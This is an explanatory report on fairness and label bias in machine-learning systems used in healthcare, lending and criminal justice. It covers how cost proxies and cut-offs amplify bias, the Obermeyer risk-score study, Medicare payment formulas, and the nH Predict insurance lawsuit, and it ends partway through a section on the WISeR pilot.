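# Trustworthiness of AI in healthcare, finance and criminal justice, and how supervision can amplify bias

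## Trustworthiness, training labels and the ways a bias can grow

Hospitals, insurers, lenders and courts use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets medical care, who gets credit and who waits for trial in jail. A typical system takes a person's records and returns a score or a yes-or-no prediction, and a doctor, loan officer or judge then acts on it. Trustworthiness usually means the properties beyond average accuracy that make such a system fit to rely on, chiefly fairness, robustness and privacy. Fairness is particularly difficult in these fields because the systems learn from spending records, loan decisions and arrests, which reflect how institutions treated people as well as facts about the people themselves. A model trained on these data can reproduce any bias in that treatment or make it worse.

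A decision is high-stakes when a mistake seriously harms someone and is hard to undo. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework, gives life and liberty as examples of severe stakes. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names healthcare, finance and legal services. Patients, borrowers and defendants often cannot dispute the score an AI system gives them because they never see it.

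### What trustworthiness covers

Pawelczyk and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three properties. Fairness means avoiding bias against particular groups. Robustness means that performance holds up when the inputs differ from the training data, as when a hospital adopts a model from another hospital with different patients, or when someone alters an input slightly in order to change the output. Privacy means protecting sensitive information about the people in the training data. Its strictest common form, differential privacy, requires that the result of training be nearly the same whether or not any one person's record was included. For two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in a single record, a training procedure $M$ and any set $S$ of possible results,

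$$P(M(D_1)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D_2)\in S)+\delta,$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection.

Other lists are longer. NIST's has seven characteristics, including safety, transparency and explainability. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds truthfulness and safety to the three. The properties also interfere with one another. NIST notes that when data are sparse, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy, which can in turn affect fairness.

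### Labels and where they come from

Developers usually build such systems with supervised learning. They collect past cases, each with features (such as age, test results or income) and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on cases kept out of training and count how often its predictions match the labels.

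A training label is rarely the thing people care about. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the target, which a system claims to predict, from the proxy, a measurable variable that takes its place. A proxy label is a proxy used as the training answer, such as healthcare cost for illness or arrest for crime. Even a label that looks like a plain fact can be a proxy. If a hospital's database enters "negative" for every patient without a positive test, some of those patients were never tested.

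Supervision is whatever supplies the training labels, and it comes from three sources. The cheapest is existing records, such as bills, diagnosis codes, repayments and arrests. These records can have gaps that depend on earlier decisions, which is called the problem of selective labels. For example, a lender learns whether someone repays a loan only after granting it.

Training labels also come from people. Radiologists mark scans, and practising radiologists have an error rate of about 3 to 5%, according to research that Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) cite in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*. They also describe Amazon's internal hiring tool, which learned from résumés labelled by whether the company's managers had hired the applicant. Its developers had left gender out of the features, but other features acted as proxies for it. The tool reproduced the managers' bias, and Amazon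 scrapped it.

The remaining source of labels is another model. A developer may have a small model label the examples used to train a larger one, a setup that Pawelczyk and colleagues study. This can also happen without anyone planning it, when a model's outputs end up in its successor's training data.

All three kinds of supervision contain errors, but errors that affect all groups equally are mostly a minor problem. Label bias is error that differs systematically between groups. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives a simple formal version in which every truly positive case in group B has a fixed chance of receiving a negative label, and nothing else changes. Its motivating example is a hiring manager who scores one group's résumés too low.

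Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much damage label bias does. They switched a share of one group's positive labels to negative in the training portion of standard datasets and left the test portion alone. On chest X-rays, the model trained on the original labels detected almost the same share of true cases in men and women, with a gap of 0.01. The gap rose to 0.09 when 20% of the women's positive labels were switched, and to 0.48 when all of them were. Removing 80% of the women from the training data produced a gap of only 0.03. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training did less harm than including it with a fifth of its positives mislabelled, although most of those differences were within the noise. The test labels were the datasets' originals, including any bias they already had, so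 the experiment measures only the effect of the added bias.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Researchers have proposed many fairness measures, but a few are used most often. Here, $\hat Y=1$ denotes a positive prediction, $Y=1$ a positive true outcome, $R$ the model's score and $G$ a person's group.

The demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups in the share who receive a given prediction:

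$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

Calibration concerns the score. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,\,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid R=r,\,G=B)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0)$. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses, $P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1)$. An auditor compares both rates across groups. Which rate matters more depends on what a flag leads to. False negatives cause the harm when it leads to extra care, and false positives do when it leads to detention.

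These measures can conflict, as in the well-known dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score. They also require different information. An auditor can calculate the demographic parity difference from the predictions alone, even where nobody knows the true outcomes, but it cannot separate an unfair gap from a real difference between the groups. Calibration and the error rates require the true outcome $Y$, and in practice the auditor uses the recorded label instead. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that researchers in the field often concede that their labels might be biased but rarely measure whether they are.

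### Passing a bias on, or enlarging it

If the labels show a gap between groups, a model has inherited the bias when its predictions show about the same gap, amplified it when they show a larger one, and reduced it when they show a smaller one. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure that is zero when the bias is inherited, positive when it is amplified and negative when it is reduced. Hall and colleagues point out that a score of zero means the predictions are as biased as the labels, not that they are unbiased.

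The measure comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that women were the cook in 66% of the cooking images in a training set and in 84% of those in the trained model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this first measure mixed up the effect of a person's gender on the predicted activity with the effect of the activity on the predicted gender, and they separated the two. They also reran part of the earlier analysis with a different cut-off for predicting "man", chosen so that the same model predicted men as often as they actually appeared. The measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so nearly all of it had come from the step that turns a score into an answer.

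### How a cut-off turns 10 points into 50

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In both groups, half the people have a certain symptom, 60% of them need care, and nobody without the symptom does, so 300 people in each group truly need care. The records include everyone who needs care in A but miss a third of them in B, perhaps because people in B see doctors less often. Among people with the symptom, the labelled rate of need is therefore 60% in A and 40% in B.

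A model trained on these records, with the symptom and the group as its features, learns the rates correctly. It scores people with the symptom at 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and everyone else at 0. The hospital flags anyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the symptom | 500 | 500 |
| People who need care | 300 | 300 |
| People whose records show a need | 300 | 200 |
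| People above the cut-off | 500 | 0 |
| Accuracy against the records | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy against true need | 80% | 70% |

The gap between A and B grew from 10 points in the labels (30% against 20%) to 50 points in the decisions, which are positive for everyone with the symptom in A and no one with it in B.

The training worked correctly, and the scores only reproduced the bias in the records. The cut-off amplified that bias because it fell between 0.4 and 0.6. A cut-off of 0.35 would flag the same 500 people in each group and remove the gap. Real models use many features and produce a range of scores, so the jump is seldom this extreme, but a cut-off amplifies bias in the same way wherever many people score close to it.

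*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a similar example with images. A dataset contains images of female health workers whom nobody could identify as doctors or nurses from the image alone, and they are labelled "nurse" twice as often as "doctor". A model that always picks the likelier label calls all of them nurses, so the share labelled "nurse" rises from two thirds to 100%. A model that picks labels at random, in the proportions of the training data, keeps the share at two thirds. In the earlier medical example, random picking would hold the decision gap at 10 points, but patients with the same symptom would get different decisions by chance, which few hospitals would want to explain to them.

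The example also requires the model to have information about who belongs to which group. Without it, the model could use only the pooled rate of about 50% among people with the symptom, and it would flag all of them or none, in both groups alike, depending on which side of the cut-off that rate fell. Experiments support this. Hall and colleagues created artificial groups by inverting some images in a dataset, which let them set exactly how strongly group and label were correlated. Amplification occurred mainly when a model could recognize the group more easily than the class it had to predict. In tests by Ceccon and colleagues, switched labels did the most harm on datasets where the other features predicted the group almost perfectly. On two datasets where those features predicted the group only weakly, switching even all of the positive labels made no statistically significant difference.

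Deleting the group from the features sometimes removes the bias. In a simulation of lending with biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that it works on every fairness measure tried, while fairness constraints that rely on the biased labels fail. But in that simulation, only the label depended on the group. Amazon's developers also deleted gender, and their model was still biased.

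### Why accuracy does not catch it

NIST takes its definition of accuracy from an international standard, which defines it as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". The accepted values can be wrong. A hospital testing the model above would compare its predictions with held-out records, which omit a third of the need in B just as the training records did. The hospital would find 80% accuracy in both groups. It would count only 200 mistakes among the 300 people in B who need care and do not get it, because the records do not show that the other 100 needed care.

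A calibration check would also miss the problem. Among people in B with a score of 0.4, exactly 40% have a recorded need, so the score looks perfectly calibrated, but 60% of them actually need care.

Suppose the hospital considers a fairer rule that flags everyone with the symptom in both groups. This rule is right about true need 80% of the time overall and the trained model 75%, but the figures are reversed when both are checked against the records. A team that picks whichever scores higher on the records will therefore pick the less accurate model, and more data from the same source will only make the team more confident in that choice. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports a similar reversal in income prediction. Of five strategies for deciding which new cases to label, the one with the smallest accuracy gap between men and women on the observed labels could be the most biased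 when measured against gold-standard labels.

It is often claimed that reducing bias lowers accuracy. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this claim. When the features carry little information and one outcome is more common, the most accurate possible classifier almost always predicts that outcome, and any correction makes it less accurate. The proof is sound, but it assumes the labels are correct. In the hospital example, the fair rule lowers accuracy by five points when measured against the labels but raises it by five points when measured against the true outcomes.

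Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem in criminal justice, a paper whose classifier supposedly distinguished criminals from non-criminals by their faces with very high accuracy. The criminals' photographs were mugshots, and the others came from professional networking profiles. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argued that the classifier was detecting smiles. Testing it on held-out photographs from the same two sources could not have exposed the mistake.

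Breaking the results down by group helps. Even when judged against the biased records, the hospital's model has a false negative rate of zero in A and 100% in B, a gap that anyone who computed it would investigate. If the gap were smaller, the hospital could easily attribute a difference in flags to lower need in B, since the records do show lower need there. Settling the question requires measuring need without relying on the records, for instance by examining a random sample of people from both groups.

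Wang and Russakovsky give a similar warning about their own measure. It treats the labels as correct, so a crime-prediction tool trained on arrest records can show no amplification and still be unfair.

### When predictions become the next labels

Many institutions retrain their models on newer data, which may include the model's own output. Suppose half of the hospital's next training set comes from the old record-keeping and half from cases where staff entered the model's flag as the diagnosis. Among people with the symptom, the labelled rate rises to 80% in A and falls to 20% in B. Over the whole population, the label gap grows from 10 points to 30, with no change in anyone's health. The gap stays at 30 points if later training sets keep the same mixture, but grows to 50 if all the new labels come from the model.

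Taori and Hashimoto derive a general limit for this kind of feedback loop. Let each round add $m$ new examples with human labels and $k$ with the model's labels, and suppose that a single round of training never shifts the bias by more than some amount $e$. However many rounds follow, the predictions then stay within

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,e$$

of the bias in the original human labels. With equal numbers of each the multiplier is 2, with nine model labels for every human one it is 10, and with no fresh human labels there is no limit. In their experiments, gender bias in image labelling grew over repeated rounds, as the large one-round error had led them to expect. Text generators that drew their words at random stayed much more stable than ones that searched for the likeliest sentence.

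The limit is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the model's predictions never change which cases appear in the data. This is reasonable for holiday photographs but not for lending, where a refused applicant produces no repayment record. Second, it measures drift from the original human labels. In the hospital example, those labels already missed a third of the need in B, so a loop that met the limit would still keep its predictions close to the wrong figure.

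## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to decide which patients to enroll. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The disparity came from the training label, because the developer had trained the model to predict how much a patient would cost as a proxy for how ill the patient would be.

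The study followed primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctor, who considered whether to enroll them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's risk score, calculated from the previous year's insurance claims, with the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia than White patients with the same score.

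To estimate how many places in the program were affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure does not predict what a better score would achieve, because the simulation used patients' later conditions, which could not be known when a score was calculated, and never brought in sicker White patients from below the cut-off.

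### How unequal care made cost a biased label

The model's features were a year of claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. Its label was total medical spending in the following year. Spending measures the care that people receive. It seems a reasonable proxy for illness because sicker people usually receive more care, but some people receive less care for the same illness. They may lack transport, be unable to leave work or distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently.

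Everyone in the study had insurance, yet care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when the comparison also accounted for which conditions they had. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts these costs accurately will therefore tend to score a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. This can happen even when race is not an input, because inputs such as past costs already reflect the difference in care.

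Two common fairness checks would have missed the problem. The score was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A comparison of selection rates would have suggested a bias in favor of Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. But Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients, so their share should have been even higher. A calibration check against health instead of cost exposed the bias, using diagnoses and test results that the hospital already had.

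The score's bias came from the cost labels, and the cut-off then turned a gap in spending into a gap in access to the program.

Doctors did little to correct the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Randomly selecting the same number of patients at each score level would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

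### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of those not used for training.

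| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so choosing a label also requires knowing what the program is for. Predicting cost was defensible, since the program was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading scores by how well they predicted cost. However, evidence indicates that such programs mainly prevent medical emergencies and do not lower total spending. This favors one of the other two labels, either of which would have led the program to admit many more Black patients.

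After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. The paper describes releasing an improved product as a goal, so the 84% comes from a test and not from hospitals using the new score.

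A hospital that has only cost data can still reduce the bias by choosing features carefully. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One used all 150 features, and the other used the 128 that remained after excluding past spending and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

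They also proved when dropping a feature helps. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $Z$ the feature in question and $X$ the remaining features. If the prediction is linear in $Z$, dropping $Z$ never increases the average squared error on the true outcome, and generally reduces it, when

$$\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)=-\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X).$$

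In this case, that would mean that among patients with the same current health, those with higher past spending later cost more but are slightly less ill. But checking the condition requires data on the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting such data for a small sample, which could guide the choice of features even if it were too small to train a model.

### Limits of the evidence

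The study examined one algorithm at one hospital. The manufacturer's national analysis shows that the problem was not limited to that hospital, but that analysis also examined the same algorithm.

The study's deeper limitation is its assumption, shared by the industry, that the patients with the greatest need benefit most from the program. Testing this would require comparing similar patients with and without the extra care. If some very ill patients gain little from more appointments, some places would go to the wrong people even if illness were measured perfectly.

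The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it comes from recorded diagnoses. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much such records miss. They studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrollment, whether or not a doctor had requested it. Of the participants whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for kidney disease and 62% for anemia. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, so not all of these were missed cases. Still, models trained on the records found 23% to 29% fewer of the people with abnormal results but no recorded diagnosis than models trained on the blood tests.

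These gaps do not always disadvantage the same groups. In the Biobank data, anemia was more likely to be recorded for non-white participants and those in the most deprived areas. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) found the opposite pattern for diabetes. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was one of its features. If Obermeyer's hospital also missed more illness in its Black patients, the true gap was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

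### Milliman's reply

Some cost-prediction models may not have this bias. The actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own models after the study appeared, and *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) reported no sign of it. The test covered 135,247 Black members of Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, and an equal number of White members with a similar spread of ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black members had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White members 21.7. The difference stayed below 5% in all 10,000 random resamples of the data, compared with 26% at the hospital.

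Both Milliman models predict cost without measurable bias, so a cost label does not always produce such bias. Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoid it by leaving out past costs and making little use of procedure codes. The feature experiment by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues supports this explanation.

Milliman's own figures suggest another explanation, which is that the cost label may have been less biased in its data. In its age-matched sample, Black and White members had almost the same number of chronic conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but Black members cost more, at $978 a month against $915. At the hospital, Black patients had cost less than equally ill White patients. If the label was less biased in Milliman's data, the test is weak evidence of how its models would perform on patients like the hospital's.

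The test was also weaker than the original study. Milliman counted conditions from insurance claims and had no laboratory results to compare their severity. Rode and Leida acknowledge that the analysis misses undiagnosed conditions, which could be another source of bias if they are more common in one group. Milliman also had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product, although the report includes its less favorable findings, such as larger errors in predicting costs for Black members.

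### Finding a distorted label early

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in a product that was already in use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method for detecting a distorted label before anyone trains the full model. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. For each group of patients with a given label, AEquity trains the autoencoder on samples of increasing size and uses how quickly the reconstruction error falls to estimate how many examples a model would need to learn the group's pattern. If the estimates differ between Black and White patients with the same label, the label may be picking out different kinds of patients in the two groups.

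The researchers tried this on the three labels from the Obermeyer study, with a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. Among patients labeled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for the two groups differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.4. When the label was the number of chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. The AEquity result therefore matched the earlier study's finding that this label was less biased, and it used about 3% of the data.

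The answer to this test was already known, and the method has limits. It can only compare labels that someone has already thought of and collected. It cannot show why groups differ, as Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge. Similar estimates do not prove that a label is right, since it could be equally wrong for both groups. In the low-risk group, the racial difference remained significant under all three labels, though it was smallest for chronic conditions.

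Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test for a finished score. The evaluator names one or more acceptable outcomes $Y_j$ and an outcome $\tilde Y$ that the score should not be predicting, all of them yes-or-no. The test adjusts the score to each outcome and measures its average error, or expected loss $E[L]$. The score passes only if the data show that

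$$E[L_{\tilde Y}]>E[L_{Y_j}]\quad\text{for every } j.$$

In the test, a hospital could use high illness as the acceptable outcome and high spending as the unacceptable one. Coston has demonstrated the test on admissions and criminal justice data but not on health scores. A failure is inconclusive because there may be too little data to show a real difference.

Neither method covers what happens after a hospital starts using a score. In *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, Nakagomi (2026) uses the Obermeyer case to argue for tracking health effects across groups after deployment. The impact assessments in the EU's AI Act and in Canada do not systematically do this.

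### Medicare's payment formula

Spending is also the label in one of the largest prediction systems in US healthcare. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to traditional Medicare, and the government pays them a set amount for each member. A formula trained on past spending in traditional Medicare calculates this amount by predicting the member's spending from age, sex and diagnosed conditions. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) puts the plans' annual spending at more than $450 billion.

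Research on fairness in such formulas first focused on groups whose spending they underpredict, since insurers have a reason to avoid members whose care costs more than the payment. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, built fairness for these groups into the training objective. For most racial minorities in Medicare, however, the formula appears to overpredict spending. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, fitted an approximation of it to data on 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. Predicted spending exceeded actual spending by $691 a year for Black members and $1,088 for Hispanic members, and fell short by $129 for White members.

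Compared with actual spending, the formula appears to overpay for Black and Hispanic members. But their spending is probably low because they have less access to care, so matching payments to it more closely would build in that disadvantage. Adding race as a feature could do the same. The averages may also hide underpayment for the sickest members. *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model's Accuracy Among Subpopulations*, a study by the consultancy Avalere, found that the formula begins to underpredict spending for Black and Hispanic members as their number of diagnosed conditions rises.

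Reitsma and colleagues estimated what members of each minority group would cost if they used care as White members do. They fitted a regression to White members only and applied it to everyone else. The predicted cost was $518 a year above what the current formula pays for Black members and $513 above for Hispanic members.

One way to reach these targets is to add or subtract a fixed amount for each member according to race. The other is constrained regression. If $y_i$ is a member's actual spending, $x_i$ the features, $\beta$ the payment weights and $t_g$ the chosen gap between predicted and actual spending for group $g$, which has $n_g$ members, the method solves

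$$\min_\beta\sum_i(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}(x_i^\top\beta-y_i)=t_g\ \text{ for each } g,$$

while keeping total predicted spending equal to total actual spending. It reaches the targets by changing the payments for particular health conditions, so a White member with a condition that is more common in minority groups also attracts a higher payment.

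Both methods were almost as accurate as the original formula, which explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, while the adjusted versions explained 12.6% or 12.7%. The difference is small because individual spending varies so widely (its standard deviation is $18,581) that moving payments by a few hundred dollars barely affects the fit.

Unlike the repair of the hospital score, this approach keeps the biased label and corrects for it with a target that someone must choose. The targets were estimated by assuming that White members receive the right amount of care, and the estimates are probably too low if minority members have more undiagnosed illness. The extra money would go to insurers, and the formula cannot make them spend it on better care. Reitsma and colleagues therefore argue that other policies would have to accompany the change.

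## Algorithms that limit insurance cover for patients' care

Medicare Advantage insurers keep any of their fixed payments they do not spend on care. Partly for this reason, they often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before paying for it, and some now use algorithms in these reviews. Complaints about two such systems, nH Predict and a Medicare pilot named WISeR, mainly concern refusals of care that patients needed, not differences between racial groups.

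### What nH Predict does and what the lawsuit alleges

After leaving hospital, an elderly patient may need weeks of nursing or physical therapy, known as post-acute care. The company naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much of this care a patient will need, including the length of stay and a target discharge date. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes the tool as comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

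Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for 19 days in a nursing facility in July and then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary. His family appealed, lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth).

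The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict's estimates override doctors' judgments. They rely heavily on reporting by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, which described a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. They also allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections. The target is the better supported of these claims because, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, it came from naviHealth's internal documents. The plaintiffs make some other claims only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they think the claims are true but cannot yet prove them.

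UnitedHealth denies the allegations. A spokesman said the tool is "not used to make coverage determinations" (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, 2023). He described it as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This could accurately describe the official procedure even if staff were under pressure to finish by the projected date.

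The court has not decided who is right. OECD's *UnitedHealthcare Faulty AI Denial Lawsuit Advances in Federal Court* (2025) reports that a judge allowed parts of the lawsuit to proceed in February 2025. In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on the algorithm. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records on whether the company designed the algorithm to override doctors' clinical judgment. The case was still open in late September, when Potter wrote about it. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

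### How an average becomes a limit

An accurate prediction of average need can still be a bad limit on one patient's cover. Suppose ten patients have identical inputs but need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 24 and 50 days of care. A model that estimates $E[Y\mid X=x]$, the average need $Y$ among patients with features $x$, predicts 17 days for all of them, but the insurer has to decide about one patient's $Y$. Seven of the ten go home before day 17. If cover stops after day 17, the other three lose 1, 7 and 33 days, almost a quarter of all the care the group needs.

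Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, could have been one of the three. Surgeons had fixed her leg in place with a frame and pins, and according to the complaint, she could not walk until a further operation. Her doctor expected her to need about three months of care, but UnitedHealth ended her cover after 17 days.

The effect of the 1% target depends on whether managers applied it to each patient or to the average over many patients. If they applied it to each patient, the projection became a limit on the stay, because 1% of a 17-day projection is about four hours. An accurate model would meet a target for the average without anyone cutting a stay short. The complaint's phrase, "to keep stays at skilled nursing facilities within 1%", fits either reading.

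A limit of this kind could also distort the data used for later predictions, because a stay cut short by a denial would count as evidence that the patient needed no more care. If everyone in the example leaves when cover stops, the three longest stays each end at 17 days, and the average falls to 12.9. A model retrained on those records would predict 12.9 days. Using that as the next limit would lower the average to about 11.5, although patients' needs had not changed.

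This is an inference about how such a system could fail, and it has not been documented in nH Predict. A developer could avoid this failure by recording a stay that ended in a denial as a minimum, such as "at least 17 days", and by checking what happened to the patient next. According to the complaint, Carol Clemens, also a plaintiff, fell three days after she went home and was in an emergency room with bleeding in the brain three days after the fall. If a database stored only her length of stay, she would appear to have recovered quickly.

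Denying care could also make an algorithm's prediction look right. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) describes a scenario in which an algorithm rates a patient as high-risk and her insurer refuses the care her doctor requested. Her condition worsens while she waits for an appeal, and this decline appears to confirm the rating.

### Where the 90% error rate comes from

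Social media posts and news reports often repeat the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the lawsuit and refers to denials reversed on appeal. According to the original complaint, quoted in BenefitsPRO (2023), federal administrative law judges reversed about 90% of the denials that reached them. The amended complaint alleges, on information and belief, that "over 90 percent of patient claim denials" are reversed, either by those judges or in the insurer's internal appeals.

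Taken literally, the amended claim contradicts the rest of the complaint, which states that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Appeals cannot reverse 90% of all denials if hardly anyone appeals. The 0.2% figure is also doubtful because it comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the marketplace plans set up under the Affordable Care Act.

According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers together made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

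This is the problem of selective labels again, since an appeal result exists only for the denials that someone contested. Let $a$ be the share of denials that people appeal, $r$ the share of appeals that succeed and $u$ the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Assuming that every appeal reaches the right answer, the error rate among all denials is

$$ar+(1-a)u.$$

Appeals data give $a$ and $r$ but not $u$. At the Medicare Advantage rates, 120 out of 1,000 denials lead to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals succeed. The total number of wrong denials then depends on how many of the other 880 were wrong.

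| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Error rate among all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 184 | 18.4% |
| 50% | 536 | 53.6% |
| 80% | 800 | 80% |
| 100% | 976 | 97.6% |

The error rate equals the reversal rate only if unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones. Unappealed denials are probably wrong less often, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or do not know they can.

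Appeals are also an imperfect measure. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually gives in when a case reaches an administrative law judge. If so, many reversals at that stage show only that the company chose not to argue. An appeal can also wrongly uphold a denial. Lokken, Clemens and a third plaintiff, Frank Perry, all lost appeals that their lawyers say they should have won. And because a denial is not a prediction, an error rate for nH Predict would have to include the patients whose cover continued.

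The reversals are still evidence of a serious problem, since about 300,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 were overturned on appeal. That total covers every insurer and every kind of care, with or without an algorithm, so it can't be used to judge how well nH Predict works. To find that out, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of its cases, including denials that nobody appealed.

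### WISeR, Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorization. It made fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, according to Potter. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It applies to more than a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

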